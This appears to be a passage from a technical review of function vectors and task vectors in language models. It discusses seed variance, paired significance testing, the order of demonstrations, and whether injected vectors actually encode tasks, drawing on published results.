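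Neither interval includes the variation between training runs. Şahin and colleagues trained two more pairs of models with new seeds, but on AMD instead of Nvidia hardware, in a different number format, and for 18,000 steps instead of 19,900. The main pattern held. On target-excluded prompts, both kinds of model stayed below 3% until step 3,000 and then improved together. In the two new ordinary models, 8 and 9 heads reached an induction score above 80% at some point, compared with 12 in the main run. The seed, hardware and number format all changed, so any of them could explain that difference.

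### How the spread differs between tasks

In one of Todd and colleagues' zero-shot experiments, scores on the past-tense task vary far more than scores on the other five tasks. The third column is calculated from their standard deviations, and the last column gives the size of each full data set.

| Task | Accuracy and standard deviation | 95% interval for the mean | Pairs in the data set |
|---|---|---|---|
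| English to French | 44.7 ± 1.2% | ± 1.5 | 4,705 |
| Antonym | 48.2 ± 2.0% | ± 2.5 | 2,398 |
| Capitalise | 70.5 ± 2.4% | ± 3.0 | 813 |
| Country to capital | 83.2 ± 2.7% | ± 3.4 | 197 |
| Plural | 47.0 ± 3.4% | ± 4.2 | 205 |
| Past tense | 19.7 ± 5.9% | ± 7.3 | 293 |

The three tasks with the most pairs have the smallest spreads. Small test sets probably explain part of the larger spreads on the other tasks. If each seed draws new test items, the score varies even when the vector is equally good every time, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For the past tense, that would be 4.0 points with 100 test items and 5.9 points with 45. The same problem affects *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), which reports the mean and standard deviation of five trials with 50 new test prompts each. At an accuracy of 80%, drawing 50 new prompts is enough to give a standard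 deviation of 5.7 points.

The demonstrations behind the vector probably matter less here, because Todd and colleagues average over 100 prompts. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) reports that the average of many task vectors consistently works better than the individual vectors, and that vectors for the same task differ less from one another when each prompt has more demonstrations. Still, the published spreads combine all these sources, so they don't show how much of the variation comes from extraction and how much from testing.

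With only five seeds, the standard deviation is also uncertain. If scores follow a normal distribution, the true value could be from 3.5 to 17 points for the past tense and from 0.7 to 3.4 for French. These ranges nearly overlap, even though the two tasks are the most and least variable of the six. A ranking of tasks by how much their scores vary is therefore not very reliable.

A score that varies little across seeds can still change from one experiment to another. Todd and colleagues' main zero-shot average for the same model and tasks is 57.5 ± 1.7%, compared with 52.2% for the scores in the table above. The gap is about three times the reported standard deviation, so the two experiments probably differed in something besides the seed.

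### Choosing demonstrations and ordering them

*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) provides the best-known early evidence that the order of demonstrations matters. They took four labelled film reviews from SST-2 and tried all 24 orders on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. Some orders gave an accuracy above 85%, while others did about as well as guessing. Most of the bad orders made the model give one label far too often.

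An order of demonstrations that worked well for one model could work poorly for another. One order scored 88.7% on the GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 51.6% on the one with 0.8 billion. When Lu and colleagues gave the GPT-2 models more demonstrations, accuracy rose but still varied widely between orders.

Differences in newer models are much smaller, at least on average. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the demonstrations' order from the effect of their selection. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who extracted vectors from different tokens.) They tested 15 models, 14 of them open models with up to 27 billion parameters. For each data set they drew ten sets of demonstrations, put each set into ten orders, and tested all 100 prompts on the same 500 questions.

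Reordering one set of demonstrations gave scores an average standard deviation of 0.0197, or about 2 percentage points. Changing the set while keeping the order fixed gave 0.0225, only 14% more. The gap was larger when the model had to write out an answer, as in mathematics problems. On those tasks, the spread from changing the set was 46% larger than the spread from reordering it, compared with 9% larger in classification.

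These two numbers are not pure measures of selection and order. Let $a_{ij}$ be the accuracy with set $i$ in order $j$, and split it into four parts:

$$a_{ij} = \mu + s_i + o_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $s_i$ is how good the set is in general, $o_j$ is how good the order is in general, and $e_{ij}$ is everything specific to that combination of set and order. Reordering a set changes $o_j$ and $e_{ij}$, while changing the set changes $s_i$ and $e_{ij}$. Both measures therefore include the variation in $e_{ij}$, which makes them more similar.

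If no order is good in general, all the variation from reordering comes from $e_{ij}$, and the standard deviation of $s_i$ would be $\sqrt{0.0225^2 - 0.0197^2}$, or about 0.011. Some of $e_{ij}$ is also luck with individual questions. If a fifth of the 500 questions were toss-ups for the model, they alone would give both measures a standard deviation of 0.010. Reordering clearly changes scores in the experiment, but the similarity of 0.0225 and 0.0197 does not mean that selection and order are equally important.

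The order of demonstrations can affect scores more as a prompt gets longer. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, tested prompts with up to 128 demonstrations, each in five random orders. As they added demonstrations, the spread in scores between orders stayed low on classification tasks but increased on mathematics and detective-story questions, whose demonstrations include written-out reasoning. They plot this for two models with 14 billion parameters each, and the trend also held with a separately drawn set of demonstrations.

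All three studies measured few-shot accuracy, mostly on benchmarks outside the function-vector suites, although SST-2 and AG News appear in both. The finding about reasoning is probably the least relevant, because demonstrations of capitals or plurals contain no reasoning steps. The order of the demonstrations should matter less for a function vector averaged over 100 prompts than for one from a single prompt, but none of these studies tested that.

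### A direct measurement with function vectors

Xiong and colleagues measured how the accuracy of function vectors varies with the demonstrations. One of their tasks is to remove repeated letters from a sequence, so that "b h d e h" becomes "b h d e". They extracted vectors from eight demonstrations, compared with the 1,000 that Todd and colleagues use, and repeated this with ten seeds, keeping the same 128 test sequences.

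They compared function vectors with task vectors and with their own method, the task operator. It rescales the output of each attention head and then adds a vector, so its effect depends on the query. These are the means and standard deviations:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Task vector | 1.0 ± 0.5% | 6.9 ± 2.7% |
| Function vector | 16.6 ± 5.1% | 55.8 ± 5.8% |
| Task operator | 26.9 ± 9.8% | 63.9 ± 8.7% |

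A standard deviation of 5 to 6 points is large enough to change the outcome of many comparisons. It also excludes variation from the choice of test items, because the test set was fixed. For the function vector in Qwen3-8B, drawing a new set of 128 sequences could add variation with a standard deviation of up to about 4.4 points.

Results from a single seed would have been misleading. In Xiong and colleagues' main comparison, which uses one draw of demonstrations, the task operator scored 17.2% on Qwen3-4B (22 correct answers) and the function vector scored 16.4% (21 correct answers). Over ten seeds, the average gap was 10.3 points.

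This is only one task, and it is not in Todd and colleagues' suite. Xiong and colleagues did not repeat their translation and plural tasks with several seeds. With function vectors from eight demonstrations, scores on word tasks could vary more or less across seeds than scores on this task.

### Comparing two methods on the same items

A comparison is more precise when both methods face the same luck. If two vectors come from the same demonstrations and answer the same queries, an easy test set raises both scores and largely cancels out in the difference. With several seeds, a researcher can subtract one score from the other for each seed and then compute the mean and standard deviation of the differences. If the two methods' scores have standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$ and correlation $\rho$, the differences have variance

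$$s_d^2 = s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho\, s_A s_B$$

Pairing helps when the correlation is positive, meaning that seeds that are good for one method tend to be good for the other. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the methods were equally good. Xiong and colleagues report a paired p-value of about 0.01 for the gap between the task operator and the function vector in Qwen3-8B. Treating the two sets of ten scores as unrelated would give about 0.03.

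McNemar's test applies the same idea to single test items. Suppose a researcher tests vectors A and B on the same 100 queries, with these invented results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 40 | 18 |
| A wrong | 6 | 36 |

On the same 100 queries, vector A scores 58% and vector B scores 46%. Both succeed or both fail on 76 of them, which the test excludes because they don't show which vector is better. Of the other 24, A alone succeeds on 18 and B alone succeeds on 6. If the vectors were equally good, each of these 24 queries would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 2.3% of the time. A test that treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of 100 queries would give a p-value of about 9%.

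Two scores can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap. When Şahin and colleagues tested their two models on naming the country where a landmark is located, the ordinary model scored 32.8 ± 3.2% and HAPAX scored 36.6 ± 3.3%. Both models answered the same 836 items, and the difference is significant under McNemar's test, which compares their answers item by item.

The significance test accounts only for chance in the choice of test items. A significant result shows that the two trained models differ, but another training seed might reverse their order. Similarly, if every query follows the same eight demonstrations, a significant result doesn't show whether A is better in general or only with those eight.

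### Testing many tasks

Testing each of the 34 tasks separately at a 5% threshold would produce an average of 1.7 significant differences between two equally good models. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such difference would be 83%.

Şahin and colleagues correct for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

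$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\, q$$

where $q$ is the acceptable share of false positives, here 5%. The $k$ smallest p-values then count as significant. Suppose five tasks have p-values of 0.003, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three tasks pass. The fourth fails although its p-value is below 0.05. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which tries to avoid even one false positive, would require every p-value to be below 0.01 and would keep only the first task.

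After this correction, the two 1-billion-parameter models still differ significantly on 22 of the 34 tasks with standard prompts. HAPAX does better on 13 of them and the ordinary model on nine, although their average scores are nearly equal.

### How many seeds to run

The number of seeds should depend on how small a difference the researcher wants to detect. This table gives the half-width of a 95% interval, in percentage points, for the smallest and largest standard deviations in Todd and colleagues' table:

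| Number of seeds | Standard deviation of 1.2 | Standard deviation of 5.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 14.7 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

Five seeds are plenty for English to French but not for the past tense, where an interval of plus or minus two points would take about 36. A sensible approach is to run five or ten seeds first, estimate the standard deviation, and then calculate how many more are needed. Three seeds give a poor estimate, and *PULSE* describes the variance estimate from its three as coarse.

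The relevant spread for comparing two methods is the standard deviation of their paired differences. Xiong and colleagues' p-value for Qwen3-4B implies that this was about 10 points, if they used a t-test. Ten seeds were enough to establish a gap of 10.3 points. With five, the confidence interval would have extended about 12 points either side of that gap and included zero.

Running more seeds reduces only the uncertainty from whatever the seed changes. If each seed draws new demonstrations, the uncertainty from a fixed test set of 93 currencies remains, and reducing it requires more test items. New demonstrations also don't show how much a result depends on the training run. Repeating the training takes a lot of compute, since each of Şahin and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter models took about 576 GPU-hours. Giving two models the same starting weights removes one source of difference between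 them, but a single pair cannot show how much the gap would vary across pairs.

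## Does a high score show that the vector carries the task?

Researchers often treat a high injection score as evidence of what a vector contains. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. With the vector, the model performs a task that it does not perform without it.
2. Nothing else in the prompt indicates the task.
3. So the vector carries the task.

Todd and colleagues compare a function vector to a function reference in a computer program, which lets the program run a function but contains none of the function's code. In this sense, one of several possible, a vector carries the antonym task if it picks out that task from everything else the model can do, even if the vector contains no opposites.

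The month-shifting experiment gives reason to doubt the first premise, because its vectors raised accuracy while mostly making the model do a different task. Even if the answers do fit the intended task, the vector might produce them by some simpler means than specifying the task, or something else in the prompt might reveal the task.

### Promoting the right kind of word

A vector could score well on capitals even if it contained only a list of likely answers and nothing about which city belongs to which country. If it made every capital city more probable by the same factor, the model's top answer after "Egypt" would be Cairo, because the model presumably already assigns Cairo a higher probability than Paris or Lima.

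Function vectors do seem to contain such lists. When Todd and colleagues converted GPT-J's capitals vector directly into token probabilities, the top five tokens were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. The plural vector gave plural nouns such as "cards" and "helmets". Two of the six main tasks were clear exceptions. The antonym vector gave words related to reversal, such as "counterpart" and "negate", and the English-to-French vector gave nonsense.

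To test whether the list is enough, they built new vectors whose token probabilities matched those of the originals. One version matched only the top 100 tokens, and the other matched all 50,000 or so. These are the zero-shot accuracies:

| Task | Original vector | Top 100 tokens matched | All tokens matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
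| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

For four of the six tasks, the top 100 tokens are nearly useless on their own. Capitals are different, and 58.1% is roughly what one would expect if promoting a list of cities does much of the work. (The standard deviation over seeds is 18.5 points, so the exact figure means little.)

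The last column is harder to interpret. The 50,000 probabilities all come from a vector of 4,096 numbers, so a perfect match would determine the vector's direction almost completely. It would not determine the length, because the model rescales its final state before computing probabilities. The rebuilt vectors must therefore differ from the originals in length, or in details that hardly affect the probabilities. Either difference could lower the score, so a lower score doesn't show that the originals contain something no list of words could express.

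The model's output after injection is more direct evidence. With the query "South Africa", the capitals vector raised the log probability of "Pret", the start of "Pretoria", by 4.7, making it about 110 times as likely. It also raised the log probabilities of the first tokens of Johannesburg, Durban, Cape Town and Kimberley by 3.7 to 4.2. Moscow, Paris and London, which top the vector's own list, rose by only 1.0 to 1.3. A vector that promoted all capitals equally would not produce this pattern. But the pattern fits "name a city in this country" about as well as "name the capital", and Todd and colleagues report only a few such examples.

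### Shifting one word to another

Another simple explanation is that a function vector might be a fixed shift like those found in some word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. In these embeddings, adding one fixed vector to a country's vector gives approximately the vector for its capital.

Antonyms provide a neat counterexample. Let $w$ be the vector for "big" and $w'$ the vector for "small". If one shift $v$ turns each word into the other, then

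$$w + v = w' \quad \text{and} \quad w' + v = w$$

Adding the equations gives $2v = 0$. The shift is zero, which would make "big" and "small" the same word.

A model doesn't need exact equality, since the right word only has to beat the others. The argument survives this change if the model predicts the word whose vector has the largest dot product with the shifted one. To give the opposite instead of repeating the query in both directions, the shift would have to satisfy

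$$w' \cdot (w + v) > w \cdot (w + v) \quad \text{and} \quad w \cdot (w' + v) > w' \cdot (w' + v)$$

When we add these, $v$ cancels, leaving $0 > \lVert w - w' \rVert^2$, which is impossible. This version of the proof assumes that the model uses the same vectors to read words and to predict them, so it doesn't apply to the many models that use two different sets.

The proof also does not rule out a shift that works in only one direction. If a data set listed every pair both ways, such a shift could score 50%, and GPT-J's antonym score is 48.2%. An argument against a shift therefore needs evidence that the same vector works in both directions.

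Todd and colleagues give examples of this for a similar task, naming the next item in a sequence. With the next-item vector, GPT-J answered "Monday" for "Sunday" and "Tuesday" for "Monday". It also answered "January" for "December" and "a" for "z", where the unmodified model repeated the query. If every step from one day to the next were the same shift, seven of them would lead from Sunday back to Sunday, so the shift would again have to be zero. Next-item and previous-item vectors clearly raised accuracy in GPT-J and in all three sizes of Llama 2, although these tasks also include numbers, which do not form a cycle.

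The layer at which a vector works is further evidence that it does more than shift word meaning. A shift in word meaning should work at any layer, because the residual stream would carry it unchanged to the output. Yet function vectors have almost no effect in the last layers, and in Llama 2 70B accuracy drops sharply after layer 48 of 80. Todd and colleagues conclude that the middle layers have to process the vector before it can affect the answer. The residual stream also tends to grow longer from layer to layer, so a vector of fixed length changes it less, which could explain part of the drop. But that would more naturally produce a gradual decline than a sharp drop, so Todd and colleagues' explanation seems better.

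None of this rules out every shortcut. Opposites occur in similar contexts, so a word's antonym is often among the words most closely associated with it. A vector that only stopped the model from repeating the query might therefore produce some antonyms without representing oppositeness.

### Adding and subtracting tasks

If function vectors only promoted likely answers, adding them together should promote a mixture of answers. Todd and colleagues' compound tasks require a specific answer. When the task is to give the capital of the last country in a list, a vector that promoted capitals in general would not favor that country's capital over the others.

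The calculated vectors, each made by adding two simpler vectors and subtracting a third, did well on this task in GPT-J. The results from the larger models are less consistent:

| Task and model | Ten demonstrations | Extracted vector | Calculated vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the last country, GPT-J | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Capital of the last country, Llama 2 13B | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
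| Capital of the last country, Llama 2 70B | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| French for the last word, GPT-J | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| French for the last word, Llama 2 13B | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| French for the last word, Llama 2 70B | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Average of eight tasks, GPT-J | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Average of eight tasks, Llama 2 13B | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Average of eight tasks, Llama 2 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

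On average, the calculated vectors do about as well as the extracted ones. The successes suggest that choosing an item and transforming it are partly separate in these models, as Todd and colleagues propose. The calculated vector for French translation fails in all three models, even though Llama 2 70B translates the last word 84% of the time after demonstrations. The capitals result also reverses between GPT-J and Llama 2 13B. A successful sum is good evidence that its vectors represent parts of a task, but so far nobody can predict which sums will succeed.

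### Abilities the model already shows

A high score is weaker evidence that the vector carries the task if the model was already inclined to do the task on the test prompt, because the vector may then contribute very little. Vectors also fail when the model lacks the ability to do the task, but this doesn't count against the claim that they carry it.

*Steerable but Not Decodable*, from April 2026, has the most data on this question. It covers 12 tasks, with eight templates per task, on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. The study calls its vectors function vectors, but each is a mean difference, the average residual stream over 15 prompts with five demonstrations each minus the average over the same 15 queries without demonstrations. The scores come from the best layer and strength.

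The vectors transferred well between templates, with accuracy only 2 to 6 percentage points lower on average when the test template differed from the extraction template. The four template styles were ordinary sentences, questions, formal phrases and symbolic forms such as "antonym(full) =". Transfer within a style was no better than transfer between styles in any model.

The extraction template mattered much more. In Llama 3.1 8B Base, the antonym vector scored 0.92 with the template "Given the word full, the antonym is" and 0.10 with "full has the opposite meaning of". A vector that did well in its own template usually did well in the others, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.93.

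These scores cannot support the argument from injection to content, because every template names the task, which makes the second premise false. They do show how a vector's success depends on the model's own ability:

| Task and model | Query alone | Five demonstrations | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category of a thing, Llama 3.1 8B Base | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Category of a thing, Gemma 2 9B Base | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
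| Country to capital, Llama 3.1 8B Base | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Country to capital, Gemma 2 9B Base | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colour of an object, Llama 3.1 8B Base | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Colour of an object, Gemma 2 9B Base | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Spell a word backwards, Llama 3.1 8B Base | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Spell a word backwards, Gemma 2 9B Base | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

Across tasks, accuracy with the vector correlates with accuracy on the query alone, at 0.72 to 0.87 depending on the model. The study concludes that the vectors redirect existing abilities rather than teach new ones. A correlation was likely anyway, because some tasks are easier than others under all conditions. Few-shot accuracy is a slightly better predictor. In the three base models, the published averages give correlations of 0.92, 0.86 and 0.94 with few-shot accuracy, compared with 0.87, 0.79 and 0.87 for the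 query alone. Accuracy with the vector therefore seems to depend more on whether the model can do the task with demonstrations than on whether it can do it without them.

The study's main finding is that steering can work even when the answer is undetectable inside the unmodified model. To look for the answer, the study used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream after each layer into token probabilities as if it were the final state. The lens counts as successful if the answer's first token is among the top ten for more than 10% of the queries at some layer. Each combination of task and model is one case:

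| | Vector works | Vector fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 cases | 3 cases |
| Lens does not find the answer | 10 cases | 1 case |

The ten cases in the lower left would count against the idea that a vector merely strengthens an answer the model is about to give. In the most striking case, capitals in Llama 3.1 8B Base, steering reached 0.88 with the best template, while the lens never got above 0.056.

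This comparison has a problem. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual prediction for the next token. With the capitals vector injected, the right token was in the lens's top ten for at most 7.8% of queries at any layer, including the last, yet the model named the capital most of the time. Unless the two measurements used different settings, most of the right answers must have come after the first token, or the lens must have been checked against the wrong version of the token. Vocabularies often have separate tokens for "Paris" with and without a space before it. The steering score accepts an answer anywhere in the first few tokens, while the lens covers only the next one. Also, three of the ten cases are the first-letter task, which a model can pass by repeating the query.

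The study also tried stronger decoders. A small neural network trained to predict the answer from the unmodified model's states succeeded in five of the ten cases. As a control, the researcher trained an identical network on shuffled answers, which left it no real relation to learn. On object colours, the real network had the right colour in its top ten for 82% to 88% of queries, but the control had it for 88% to 99%. There are so few colours that a network can score this high by guessing the common ones. Without the control, the study would have wrongly counted all six models' colour results as successes for the decoder.

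The plain accuracies are a better reply to the objection. On capitals, Llama 3.1 8B Base's accuracy rises from 0.08 to 0.67 with the vector, so the vector does more than strengthen an answer the model was already giving. It might still convey only "answer directly", with the template supplying the task. Injecting the vector of a different task would test this. Hendel and colleagues ran similar experiments with conflicting tasks, and the injected vector usually overrode the demonstrations in the prompt, which a general instruction to answer could not do.

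### Demonstrations, instructions and other formats

A prompt can present a task through examples or a description. If a function vector represents the task itself, both kinds of prompt should produce much the same vector. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted vectors from both kinds of prompt and compared them on about 50 of Todd and colleagues' data sets.

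To write the instructions, they had Llama 3.1 405B describe each task in words from some demonstrations, then kept the five descriptions that worked best for each model and task. An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so they used three other kinds of uninformative prompt to score the heads: sequences of tokens about as probable as the instruction, passages from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks. The three gave similar rankings, so they averaged the results. They otherwise kept Todd and colleagues' settings for models of this size, with 20 heads per vector.

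In the best models, instruction vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%, but they come mostly from different heads than demonstration vectors do. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for demonstrations had seven in common in both versions of Llama 3.2 3B, and four in both versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Even four is well above chance, since two random sets of 20 from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average. The head scores were lower for instructions, which suggests that more heads each contribute a little. The top 20 is less stable when many heads have small effects, so the overlap may understate how much the two processes have in common.

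Adding both vectors usually gave higher accuracy than adding either alone, as expected if they contain different information. But Davidson and colleagues found that in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding both, so at least part of the gain in those models comes from a stronger push in roughly the right direction.

They then chose heads using one kind of prompt and took those heads' average outputs from the other. All these mixtures did worse than the matched vectors, but in most tests the drop was smaller when the heads came from instructions and the outputs from demonstrations than the other way round. Heads that matter for instructions therefore seem to play a minor part in learning from demonstrations, while the main heads for demonstrations seem less useful for instructions.

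Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of prompt lead to different, partly overlapping mechanisms. They tested only one random seed per condition, and they note that their method cannot rule out a common representation elsewhere in the model. The lexical task heads that Yang and colleagues found may be part of such a representation, since most of them respond to both kinds of prompt.

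*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compares formats more directly. It finds that a concept's function vector from open-ended prompts is nearly at right angles to its vector from multiple-choice prompts. Within one format, vectors for different concepts are very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B. Sorting the vectors by similarity would therefore group them by format rather than concept.

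The study also built "concept vectors" from a different set of heads. It ranked heads by how similar their outputs are for prompts that share a concept, whatever the format, rather than by their effect on the answer. Vectors from the top-ranked heads group by concept across formats. The heads that most affect the answer differ from those whose outputs depend least on the format.

This doesn't mean that a function vector represents only the format. The standard procedure subtracts no baseline, so vectors from the same format could look alike just because of what the heads add on every prompt in that format. The correct output is also a letter in one format and a word in the other, so under the definition of a task as a mapping, these are two tasks and should have different vectors.

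A vector's direction is a poor guide to its function. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used seven types of prompt to extract vectors for 36 behaviours of Llama 2 7B Chat. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. These vectors were for traits of an assistant's behaviour and personality, not for word tasks, but the template study found much the same. Among vectors for the same task, similarity to the vector from the test template barely predicted how well a vector would transfer.

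A function vector extracted from demonstrations is therefore best described as one way to specify the task to the model. Todd and colleagues' tests on new templates and natural sentences show that the model can use this specification outside the format of the demonstrations, but not that it forms the same vector whenever it does the task.

### Mappings that may need more than one vector

Some tasks might need more information than one vector can supply. Tikhonov and colleagues' JSON experiment suggests this is true of tasks with long outputs, and *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* argues that the same is true of some tasks with one-word outputs. The paper conjectures that an injected task vector acts like a single demonstration, formed as a weighted sum of those in the original prompt.

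The theory behind the conjecture concerns a simplified transformer with linear attention, in which demonstrations are pairs of vectors $(x_i, y_i)$ related by $y_i = Wx_i$. In the simplest case, one layer of this model predicts the output for a query $x_q$ as

$$\hat{y} \propto \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q)$$

The demonstrations whose inputs most resemble the query count the most. If a single combined demonstration $(x_v, y_v)$ replaces all of them, the prediction becomes

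$$\hat{y} \propto y_v\,(x_v \cdot x_q)$$

The query now affects only the size and sign of the prediction. The model's estimate of $W$ has rank one, so all its outputs lie along one line.

A rank-one matrix cannot swap two different vectors unless one is the negative of the other. Suppose $Wx = y$ and $Wy = x$. All outputs of $W$ lie along one line, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Then $x = Wy = cWx = cy = c^2x$, so $c$ must be 1 or −1.

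This led the researchers to test two-way tasks, which combine a task with its reverse. For example, after

> a → A, B → b, c → C, D →

the answer is "d". They compared demonstrations with task vectors in Llama 7B, using ten demonstrations:

| Task | One way, demonstrations | One way, vector | Two-way, demonstrations | Two-way, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
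| English to French | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| English to Italian | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Present tense to past tense | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Singular to plural | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Copy a letter | – | – | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Antonym | – | – | 0.83 | 0.73 |

Copying and antonyms are their own reverse, so only the two-way columns apply to them. They are also the only two tasks in the table on which the vector still works well. The researchers see this as confirmation of the theorem, because copying corresponds to $y = x$ and antonyms to $y = -x$, the two cases it allows.

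The letter-case result is the clearest. The model does the two-way task perfectly after demonstrations, but with the vector it gives the right letter in the wrong case about half the time. Several other results are less informative because the model struggles even with demonstrations. It scores only 0.52 on the two-way past tense, for example, so the vector has little to convey.

The theory does not really explain the two exceptions. The theorem covers one pair of words at a time, but a task has many pairs. A rank-one matrix that copies "A" can't also copy "B" unless their vectors lie on the same line, and it can't reverse both "happy" and "tall" unless theirs do. Taken literally, the theory would also rule out most one-way tasks, since the vectors for Paris and Tokyo would have to lie on one line too. The rest of the model evidently computes much of what the simplified version assigns to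 $W$. The failure on two-way tasks may be real, but the rank of a matrix probably doesn't cause it.

Another possible explanation is the dummy query at the end of the prompt used to extract a task vector. If that query is a lowercase letter, the saved state may encode "uppercase next" rather than "switch the case". The model would then answer half the test queries correctly, close to the 0.55 in the table. A function vector, which averages over many prompts, might give a different result, but the study tested only task vectors.

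The claim that a vector acts like one demonstration can also be checked against accuracy. In Llama 13B, the researchers compared vectors on zero-shot prompts with ordinary prompts that had a few demonstrations:

| Task group | Vector alone | One demonstration | Two demonstrations | Four demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 68.8% | 69.5% | 78.8% | 84.8% |
| Algorithmic | 86.2% | 73.7% | 85.1% | 88.1% |
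| Translation | 73.5% | 57.8% | 75.7% | 83.3% |
| Linguistic | 85.2% | 56.2% | 76.8% | 88.9% |
| Two-way | 50.7% | 44.8% | 56.5% | 67.2% |

The vector matches one demonstration on knowledge tasks and outscores it in every other category, with a 29-point lead on linguistic tasks. If the vector does act like a single demonstration, it is an unusually good one, perhaps because it combines information from ten demonstrations.

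If one vector has too little capacity to carry the task, using several should raise accuracy. The researchers gave the model one to four demonstrations and replaced the state at every arrow with a task vector, each from a different prompt. On two-way tasks, accuracy was 1.3 to 2.1 points higher than when they replaced only the state at the last arrow. With four demonstrations, using five vectors instead of one raised accuracy from 70.4% to 72.5%. Limited capacity does not seem to be the main obstacle, because the gain was small.

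The antonym score of 0.73 fits Todd and colleagues' argument better than it fits the rank-one theory. A fixed shift could get at most one word of each pair right, so it could score at most 50% if the test covers both directions equally. To reach 73%, the vector must work in both directions for at least 46% of the pairs. This score is stronger evidence against a fixed shift than GPT-J's 48.2%, though it comes from a task vector in a different model.
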